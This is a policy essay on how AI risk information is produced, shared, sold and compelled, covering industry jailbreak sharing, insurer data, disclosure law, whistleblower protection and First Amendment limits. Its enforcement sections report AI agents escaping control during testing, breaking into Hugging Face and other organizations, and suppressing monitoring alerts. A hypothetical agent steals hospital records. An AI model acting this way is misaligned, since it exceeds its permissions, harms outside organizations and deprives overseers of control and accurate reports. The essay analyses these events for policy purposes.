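Good Judgment, an American company, sells superforecasters' estimates to businesses and governments. A client that wants an advantage over competitors has little reason to share an estimate, but some clients want their estimates made public. Twenty-one of the company's superforecasters assessed Joe Carlsmith's argument about catastrophic risk from AI in 2023. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the results.

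Insurers collect risk information when they pay claims. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover against poor performance by AI systems since 2018. Suppose an insurer covers 300 hospitals against attacks by AI agents and pays 12 claims in a year, averaging $400,000 each. It can now estimate the yearly chance of a claim at about 4%, and has reason to charge each hospital at least $16,000. A competitor without these records has to guess, so the insurer keeps the records private.

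Hospitals can still learn something from the price of insurance. If premiums double for hospitals that use a particular network filter, a manager can infer that the filter has a problem, but not what it is. American car insurers have long pooled loss records through data companies, and AI insurers could do the same if they agreed on what counts as an AI failure. But claims show how often familiar accidents happen, so they are little help in judging a model that no customer has used yet.

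### Sharing among developers

The largest developers share some risk information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry supports. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director confirmed in testimony in June 2026 (Meserole (2026)). xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not belong. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the members agreed to exchange in March 2025:

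- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Before Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum explored notifying researchers at other member companies.

Frontier Model Forum members can use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted kinds of use. For example, a company that learns of a jailbreak may test its own model against it or generate training data to fix the weakness. The list does not include warning anyone outside the group. If Larkfield were a member and told the others about its failed network filter, they could isolate their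 own agents, but the list would not clearly allow them to call a hospital that relied on the same filter.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safety protocols. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no figures and has an interest in the arrangement's success. A reader pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members face any penalty for taking information without giving any. Kolt and colleagues suggest a penalty in the form of a deposit, which each developer would pay on joining and get back in stages for taking part in good faith.

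The Forum wants lawmakers to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. That concern justifies exempting conversations between engineers, but not the incidents they discuss. If Larkfield's agent broke into the billing firm, Larkfield should have to report the break-in whether or not it had told its rivals.

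The Forum also thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better than formal reports, partly to avoid a flood of minor reports. But members-only sharing would leave regulators uninformed, along with non-members who bought the faulty filter.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the European Union

A developer can also choose who may use a dangerous model and learn what it finds. Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. Organizations with such access can repair their own software before attackers have a comparable tool, while everyone else has to prepare without seeing what the model can do to their systems.

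European authorities were among those without access in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, confirmed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 May that discussions with Anthropic had not led to access. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

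OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own new model, GPT-5.5. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026), the Commission did not yet know on 11 May which of its departments or agencies would get access.

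Competition helped here because OpenAI could gain goodwill by offering what Anthropic had not. But a company that makes an offer for commercial advantage can withdraw it once the advantage is gone. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission would obtain access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, played down the lack of access, saying companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and fix their own flaws. That may be enough for many companies, but a regulator also needs to check a developer's claims about a particular model, and it cannot do that with a different one.

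### Who pays for a forecast

The best argument for charging for risk information is that someone has to pay to produce it. Suppose a forecasting firm must spend $300,000 to estimate when AI agents will be able to break into hospital networks. Ten insurers would each gain $50,000 from the estimate and 100 hospitals would each gain $5,000, for a total of $1 million. If buyers can share the estimate freely, each will wait for another to pay, and none gains enough to cover the cost alone. If the firm can prevent sharing, it can charge each insurer $40,000 and collect $400,000.

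At that price, no hospital will buy the estimate, so half of its possible value is lost even though an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. Arrow (1959), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described this as a general problem with property rights in information. The rights reward its producer, but any price above zero leads people to use the information too little. A government that paid the $300,000 and published the estimate would get the full $1 million of value, if it picked a useful question and a competent forecaster.

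The argument from cost is much stronger for independent forecasters than for developers. Larkfield's safety team wrote the March memo to help the company plan, so Larkfield would not need sales revenue to justify the work. A duty to publish might still discourage such memos, for the reasons Polinsky and Shavell give about testing, but protecting a market for them would not solve that problem.

Members of a closed group may also speak more candidly. The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust, which fades if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. That seems plausible. A Larkfield engineer might tell five counterparts that the filter failed because nobody had tested it, while Larkfield's lawyers would prefer a public statement that "a control did not perform as expected". But the counterparts work for rivals, which gives the engineer reasons to hold back.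 A confidential report to a competent agency would also avoid publicity, and the agency is not a competitor. But the agency can impose penalties, so Larkfield may tell it less than the engineer would tell the counterparts, unless the law limits how the agency uses the report.

### When private gain exceeds public value

Economists had long argued that private markets produce too little information because others can copy it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that they might produce too much, because someone who learns a fact early can profit by trading with people who do not know it yet, even if the fact benefits nobody else.

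His example is an economy with only one good, corn. Next year has a 60% chance of being a good year, and each person will have 200 units of corn if it is and 80 if it isn't. People can trade claims that pay one unit of corn in one outcome and nothing in the other. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a bad-year claim costs 0.5.

Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. His 80 bad-year claims are worthless, but he can still sell them for 80 × 0.5 = 40 and buy 40 ÷ 0.3, or about 133, more good-year claims. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200. Nobody has grown more corn, so his entire gain comes from the people who traded with him. If everyone had learned the news before trading, nobody would have bought his bad-year claims, and each person would have kept 200 units. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast.

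The result changes when people can act on the news. Hirshleifer lets each person give up one unit of corn today to produce either 25 units in a good year or 24 in a bad one. At market prices, the good-year corn is worth 7.5 and the bad-year corn 12, so everyone prepares for a bad year. A public forecast of a good year would lead everyone to switch and produce 25 useful units each. But someone who alone knows that a good year is coming still prepares for a bad one, because he can sell his 24 claims to bad-year corn for 12 before others learn that they are worthless. He gets richer, but his private knowledge doesn't improve even his own preparations.

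The same could happen with the March memo. A fund that obtained it could bet against the shares of companies with weak network security and make money even if no hospital changed its passwords. The public benefits when people take precautions, and they can do that only if they know about the danger.

Hirshleifer noted that a speculator who has already made a bet has every reason to publish the news, because he profits when prices adjust. A speculator also has limited money and faces other risks that could move the price the wrong way. Hirshleifer found overall that where people can act on information, private spending to obtain it may be too high or too low. He illustrated overspending with a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse could not pay for the race alone, but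 several equally confident owners could pay for it together.

Investors seem likely to pay too much for some information about AI and too little for other information, relative to its value to the public. They will pay well to learn a model's release date a week early, although the public gains little from the early notice. They will pay much less to learn that an AI agent may harm hospital patients, unless the harm would move a share price.

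### Selling pacemaker flaws to a short seller

A 2016 dispute over medical devices tested these ideas. MedSec, a security research firm, said it had found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Dark Reading's *Muddy Waters Releases New Info About St. Jude Medical Device Flaws* reports that MedSec chose not to tell the company first, citing a history of inadequate responses to safety concerns. Instead it went to Muddy Waters, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls). The blog OnMedic (2016) reported that MedSec's pay depended on the bet against St. Jude.

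Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August. The firm called for a recall and predicted a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would lose close to half of its revenue for about two years, according to Security Ledger's *The Big Short* (2016). St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% during the day and closed down 5%.

As Hirshleifer predicted, Muddy Waters made its bet and then published. Its possible profit had little connection to the value of a repair. Abbott was buying St. Jude for $25 billion at the time (Newmarker), so a 5% fall in that value would be $1.25 billion. Muddy Waters could earn only part of that, depending on the size of its bet, but its profit from the same fall would have been the same whether the flaws endangered thousands of patients or none.

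Unlike Hirshleifer's speculator, who knows the truth, a short seller needs only to persuade other investors. *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016) reported that University of Michigan researchers thought the evidence did not prove that the flaws existed. Muddy Waters told IEEE Spectrum that it had left out technical details to avoid helping attackers. This was responsible, but it left patients and investors unable to check a claim made by firms that would profit if it were believed. St. Jude sued both firms in September, alleging that they had intentionally spread false information to lower its share price (*Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters*, Fortune, 2016).

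The US Food and Drug Administration settled part of the dispute in January 2017, when it confirmed that an intruder could exploit flaws in St. Jude's home transmitter to reach a patient's implant. St. Jude released a fix, and the agency knew of no patients harmed through the flaws. Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude the same month, despite the forecast that revenue would collapse.

About four and a half months passed between the report and the repair. During that time, attackers knew which devices to examine and patients had few ways to protect themselves. A doctor on MedSec's board recommended that his patients unplug their transmitters. If MedSec had told St. Jude privately and set a deadline, as software researchers often do, it could have shortened this period of public exposure. But MedSec's distrust may have been justified, and a public scandal probably made the problem harder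 to ignore.

It is also unclear whether the bet paid for any research that would not have happened otherwise. Muddy Waters wrote in its report, which Hedge Fund Alpha reposted, that MedSec contacted the firm after largely finishing its assessment of devices from the major manufacturers. MedSec may have expected to profit from its work somehow, but it had done most of that work before this buyer was involved.

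An AI evaluator that had bet against a developer would be tempted to present its findings as alarmingly as possible and to time their release to profit from the bet. A sensible rule would require anyone who learns of a dangerous flaw through special access to warn the people at risk before trading on it. This would reduce the reward for finding flaws, but evaluators could still charge for their work.

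### Exxon's climate projections

A company can also make accurate forecasts, keep many of them internal and cast doubt on such forecasts in public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares 16 temperature projections by scientists at Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil, with the warming that followed. The projections come from 12 documents dated 1977 to 2003. The paper counts a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and actual trends includes zero.

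Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. Several graphs contained more than one projection, and when the researchers counted each graph or table only once, ten of 12 (83%) passed. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in academic and government studies of the period.

The researchers also used a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement and zero means that a projection did no better than assuming no change in temperature. A projection from a 1982 internal briefing, which Exxon had marked proprietary, scored 82%, although it narrowly failed the other test. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make "reasonable predictions".

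The documents are good evidence that Exxon's scientists could forecast warming, but weaker evidence that secrecy kept the forecasts from the world. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, and independent scientists had reached similar results. The main thing the public didn't know was that Exxon's own staff agreed with them. The internal documents came from collections that were already public, so less accurate projections may remain hidden. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and ExxonMobil denies misleading the public.

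Secrecy about AI forecasts could do more damage than Exxon's secrecy about climate change, because academic scientists could build their own climate models but cannot test an AI model that a developer keeps for internal use. Journalists did not uncover Exxon's climate memos from the late 1970s until 2015. If a developer had to file its forecasts with a regulator, the regulator could compare them with the company's public statements in the same year.

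### The bill to limit free weather forecasts

In April 2005 Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania introduced a bill to stop the US National Weather Service from offering anything that "is or could be provided by the private sector". The bill, as quoted by beSpacific (2005), exempted severe-weather forecasts and warnings that protect life and property. The meteorologist Jeff Masters (2005) pointed out in *National Weather Service forecasts to be banned?* that the bill could have made the agency's ordinary forecasts illegal.

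Santorum's state had at least 14 commercial weather companies, including AccuWeather. An AccuWeather executive complained about having to compete with the government as well as with other companies, according to ABC News' *Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access* (2005). In December 2004, the Weather Service's parent agency had repealed a policy against competing with private forecasters. Santorum argued that this distracted the Weather Service from its core work of collecting observations and warning of severe weather. His supporters added that it spent too much imitating private companies and sometimes withheld critical data, such as real-time snowfall reports (Nextgov's *Santorum* (2005)).

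One opponent, who posted the text of the *National Weather Services Duties Act of 2005* (2005) online, objected that emergency services would have to wait for data from a third party and often pay for it. Taxpayers would also have paid twice, once for the observations and again for the forecast. The bill never left committee.

The bill would have kept warnings free and left ordinary forecasts to private sellers. Under a similar rule for AI, Larkfield would have to warn the billing firm in July, but only paying clients would get the March memo, and hospitals would lose the months in which they could have prepared. The people who issue warnings could also get worse at it. Meteorologists compare their routine forecasts with results every day, and AI forecasters need the same practice on frequent, minor events.

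Free weather forecasts are affordable. The Congressional Research Service's *Role of the National Weather Service and Selected Legislation* puts the Weather Service's budget for fiscal year 2016 at about $1.1 billion, excluding satellite purchases, or roughly $3.40 per US resident. Private weather companies also did good business alongside the free service, so public forecasts of AI risk would not necessarily drive out paid ones. But the government owns many of the weather instruments, while the most useful data about frontier models belong to developers. A public AI forecasting service would need a legal right to some of those data.

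### Four arrangements compared

Governments can combine these arrangements. For example, a regulator could collect developers' estimates in confidence and pay a public body to turn them into a free forecast, while private companies sell more detailed advice. The table compares the arrangements separately. Its entries are judgments based on the arguments and cases above, because nobody has measured all four for AI.

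| | Mandatory publication | Confidential reporting | Publicly funded forecasting | Commercial restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick for short notices, slower when lawyers must clear a full report | Quick to the agency, but others wait for it to act | Regular updates, but slow to reflect unreleased models without developers' data | Quick for members and clients, perhaps never for others |
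| Reach | Everyone | The agency and anyone it may tell | Everyone | Buyers, members and chosen partners |
| Candor | Low on anything that rivals, attackers or opposing lawyers could use | Higher, if the law limits how the agency uses reports | High about the forecast itself, but limited by access to data | Possibly the highest within a trusted group, though outsiders cannot check |
| Incentive to investigate | Weaker unless the law also requires testing | Mostly preserved if bad results stay private | Depends on the budget, not on sales | Strong for findings that sell, weak for harm to outsiders |
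| Risk of misuse | Attackers and rivals can read it | Leaks, or officials using reports for other purposes | Low with public data, higher with developers' data | Trading before warning, exaggeration and concealment |

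## Enforcement, protection for those who report, and legal limits

A disclosure duty works only if an authority can find out when a company has broken it. Failures to report incidents are hard to detect because the only sign may be the absence of a report. If the law had required Larkfield to report the July theft and the company had kept quiet, California's emergency office would have noticed nothing unusual.

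### Finding a report that nobody filed

Companies can discover an incident in stored records long after it happened. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for earlier incidents. By the end of September, it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. If OpenAI had deleted the data, many of those organizations might never have learned of the activity.

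The search used about 7,000 graphics processors, cost more than $500,000 a day and could last for months. Two days of searching cost as much as California's largest fine for a single violation. SB 53's reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. The act requires developers to keep unredacted copies of what they publish, but doesn't require them to keep their agents' logs.

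A data-preservation rule like the one GovAI recommends needs a penalty for violations. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes penalizing developers that fail to keep required records. Under such a rule, a gap in Larkfield's logs would itself be a violation, and the state would not have to prove what the missing logs contained.

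A false report is easier to catch than a missing one because it contains claims that someone can check. If Larkfield wrote that its agent had entered one server, and the billing firm's logs showed three, an agency with information from both companies would see the conflict. An auditor could also compare the report with Larkfield's own logs, if the audit covered incident reports.

Outsiders sometimes find what a company has not reported, as researchers did with the German wiki. The attorney general's office invites anyone who knows of similar incidents to contact it, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But to learn about a near miss that stayed inside the company, the state would need the logs or an employee willing to talk.

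### What a violation costs

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to file or publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or departs from its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

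In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For simplicity, the table uses an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro.

| Annual revenue | California's maximum for one violation | Share of revenue | EU maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 million | 0.2% | 15 million | 3% |
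| 50 billion | 1 million | 0.002% | 1.5 billion | 3% |

A company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours, and one with revenue of $50 billion does so in ten and a half minutes. If Larkfield hid an incident, lied about it and broke its own framework, the penalties could add up to $3 million, which is still trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

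The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose that hiding a break-in would save a $20 million contract and that the state has a 10% chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed $200 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the value of the contract. California's cap is far lower. The EU's maximum reaches that level for companies with revenue above about €6.7 billion. Bad publicity and lawsuits also discourage hiding, so the fine can be smaller, but California relies mostly on them.

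New York's act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's cap, these limits do not depend on the company's size.

In the EU, the Commission can also formally request documents and information from a provider under Article 91. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that does not comply or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They could help with the German wiki, where the Commission knows when OpenAI filed its report but would need internal records to establish when the company's leaders learned of the takeover. The Commission could fine OpenAI for a misleading answer even if it decided that OpenAI had never been obliged to report the episode.

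### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework requires extra safeguards for such models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

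OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk comes with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that this model lacked such autonomy. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that, without a definitive way to measure autonomy, it had relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

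The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Without OpenAI's test results, outsiders can't determine whether the model had the autonomy in question. But publication did allow the Midas Project to make its case by comparing the framework with the model's safety report, whereas it could not have noticed that a confidential filing was missing.

It also shows how weak a standard can be when a developer writes it for itself. If the developer can defend a release by pointing to ambiguity in its framework, it has a reason to leave the framework ambiguous. A regulator could remove that reason by interpreting unclear commitments against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

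### The lawsuit after the Hugging Face breach

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and, around the end of the month, subpoenaed OpenAI about it and other incidents. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission was already conducting an industry-wide inquiry and that Iowa's attorney general was leading a group from 15 states seeking information from OpenAI.

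Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

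OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over something every major AI lab had found. That complaint does not address the charge about withheld records, though it may be a fair objection to whom the state chose to sue.

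The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. Neither claim is brought under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, court orders changing OpenAI's practices, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the allegations.

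The penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 per defendant if a court counted each of 80 incidents once, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million customers who saw a misleading statement. An older consumer law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the statute written for frontier AI, but the state has to prove deception, unfairness or a nuisance, which is much harder than proving that a required form is missing.

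### Protection for employees

Employees can tell an authority about an incident that left no trace outside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for speaking up, or adopt contracts or policies that stop them. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate.

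The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A successful employee can recover legal fees.

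These provisions have the same gap as the reporting duty. Suppose a member of Larkfield's safety team told the attorney general about the theft of patient records. The theft is neither a reportable incident nor a catastrophe under SB 53, so the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of other legal violations, and argue that the theft broke another law. A sales engineer who overheard the story would have only the general law, even if SB 53 covered the theft. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who calls the billing firm or a newspaper.

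The EU's whistleblower directive goes further, covering contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects public disclosure in some cases, including when the public interest is in imminent danger. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the Act.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone whose wealth is mostly in company shares, as Daniel Kokotajlo's was. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases, but only when penalties exceed $1 million. Even the maximum fine for a single SB 53 violation would not meet that threshold, so California would have to raise the fine before it could pay for information on the same terms.

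### Safe harbors for early reports

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a company might hesitate to volunteer information. The state's evidence includes the 80 losses of control that OpenAI itself reported. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it also includes OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and an OpenAI research paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

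GovAI recommends trialing safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. Kolt and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. Pilots have long had a version of this protection.

Suppose the July theft exposes Larkfield to $5 million in fines for weak security and $5 million in compensation to the billing firm. If Larkfield says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone traces the attack to it. Reporting then costs $10 million for certain, while silence costs an average of $2 million plus a fifth of any extra fine for concealment. Reporting would be cheaper only if that extra fine exceeded $40 million. If a safe harbor waived the security fines but not the compensation, reporting would cost $5 million, and the extra fine would need to exceed only $15 million. A safe harbor therefore works best alongside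 a heavy penalty for concealment, which California lacks.

Waiving the fines partly excuses the negligence that caused the theft. ARI proposes a much narrower promise, under which the government would never penalize a truthful disclosure alone and would protect a developer that corrects its own filing errors in good faith. Complying with ARI's rules would give no immunity for the underlying conduct. This avoids excusing negligence, but Larkfield would still face the whole $10 million if it reported, so it would have little more reason to report than it does now.

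A middle course would reduce or waive fines for ordinary mistakes and leave worse conduct punishable. Larkfield should still face penalties if it:

- knowingly filed a false report or left out something important
- deleted the logs
- delayed warning the billing firm
- had seen an alarm or known about the flaw before July and carried on
- failed to fix the flaw afterward

Larkfield should still have to compensate the billing firm, which never agreed to absorb its losses so that Larkfield would report. Because Larkfield pays for the harm whether or not it reports, it keeps much of its incentive to be careful. The law could stop opposing parties from using the text of the report as an admission, but it should leave the underlying logs available to courts. Otherwise a company could shield damaging evidence by attaching it to a report.

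A pilot that waives fines for reported incidents would be safest if it started with near misses, because they leave no victims to compensate and the state gives up little by waiving the fine. If reports of near misses did not increase after a year or two, there would be little reason to extend the waiver to incidents that hurt someone.

### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts accept compelled statements of fact much more readily than compelled opinions. This is a problem for a duty to disclose forecasts, because a forecast is partly fact and partly opinion.

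The lenient rule comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that the state could make him mention the costs. A government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business offers if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

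Part of a California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, and how they handled posts in those categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found this part probably unconstitutional because it made companies express views on contested subjects. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part.

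The closest precedent for AI forecasts is even more recent. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

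The court let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated these disclosures as commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's own operations and matter to investors. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test than *Zauderer*, without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. Intermediate scrutiny requires a rule to advance a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The reporting rule met this test, partly because studies had found that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

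The court, however, thought emissions by suppliers and customers were too remote from a company's own business for reports on them to count as commercial speech, so the state had to meet strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state probably could not meet that test, since much of the data would be estimates and it had offered no evidence that this kind of reporting reduces emissions.

SB 261 also failed the strict test. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that the law made companies predict uncertain matters, such as future legislation and reputational damage, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

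Applied to AI, the ruling suggests roughly the following, though no court has considered these cases.

| Required disclosure | Closest part of the climate ruling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| What Larkfield's agent did in July | A company's own emissions | Probably allowed |
| Scores on a standard hacking test | A company's own emissions | Probably allowed |
| The chance that Larkfield's next model passes that test by September | Between own emissions and climate-risk reports | Uncertain |
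| The chance that criminals use the model to cause a catastrophe | Climate-risk reports and other companies' emissions | Probably barred |

The third row covers the most useful kind of forecast, the probability of passing a named test. A state could more easily defend requiring this disclosure because the forecast concerns Larkfield's own product and does not express a political opinion. But the forecast is still a prediction, and an unreleased model has no customers who could use it to decide what to buy. The state could argue that investors need it.

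A legislature might do better by requiring Larkfield to hand over any forecast it has already written. It is a fact that its safety team estimated 60% in March, even if the estimate is wrong. But a court might not accept the distinction between that fact and the estimate itself, and the rule would give Larkfield a reason to stop writing forecasts. The safest course is to require the company to disclose test scores and let a public body make the prediction.

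Keeping filings confidential would not necessarily protect a disclosure requirement from a First Amendment challenge. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. That case concerned freedom of association, so it is only a partial guide to how courts would treat AI disclosures.

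SB 53's incident reports look legally secure under this reasoning. Its published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more open to challenge because they contain predictions. However, SB 53 lets each developer choose its own method, whereas SB 261 prescribed a framework.

The ruling decided only whether the challengers were likely to win, and the case has gone back to the trial court. That court must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part on suppliers and customers. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* notes that the law has a clause allowing the rest to stand. For now, companies must report their own emissions, but the state cannot enforce SB 261. Any request for a rehearing was due by 23 November, and the Supreme Court could take the case later. The dissenting judge would have blocked both laws in full, reasoning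 that emissions data do not become commercial speech just because investors find them useful. If that view prevailed, even a duty to publish test scores could be in doubt.

The trial court's 2025 decision, since partly reversed, rejected the state's comparison of its climate laws with securities filings, which courts treat as part of a wider system of regulation. Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* explains that the judge did so because the laws covered private companies as well as publicly traded ones. A forecasting duty might therefore be easier to defend inside a law that also set safety standards for frontier models and used the forecasts to apply them.

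### Three federal proposals

Congress could replace the differing state rules with one federal law. OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI have each published a plan for such a law, and the plans differ most on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | The same, plus regular reports on overall risk and an outside evaluator's review | Safety frameworks, test results for released models and regular risk reports |
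| Disclosure to government | Incidents involving deployed models, and measures of AI's role in building better AI | Security details on request | Incidents, and quarterly filings on the automation of AI research |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount given | Tied to global revenue and rising with repeated violations | For knowing falsehoods, missing records and failure to meet federal standards |
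| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's plan | Kept, but federal compliance satisfies equivalent or weaker state duties |

The word "deployed" could greatly narrow the duty in OpenAI's June proposal. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later ran on an unreleased model, so the duty might not have covered the attack. OpenAI clearly improved on this plan in August, when it asked California to cover models in training and evaluation.

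Anthropic's proposal would give the public more than OpenAI's, because its regular risk reports would not depend on the release of a new model. Its penalties would also avoid the problem with California's flat cap. ARI's proposal would have companies file confidential quarterly reports with the government, and file again within four business days of a major change. These reports would contain figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research, with companies' own estimates only as a supplement. This also fits the constitutional distinction between facts and predictions. None of the three proposals lists a dated forecast of capabilities among its main requirements.

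Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and California then shortened its own deadline to 48 hours, as its advisers recommended in November. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal law would override the 48-hour rule. ARI's plan would leave the rule in force because the federal deadline protects the public less. Under Anthropic's plan, the rule's survival would depend on whether the federal law as a whole was strong enough to justify preemption.

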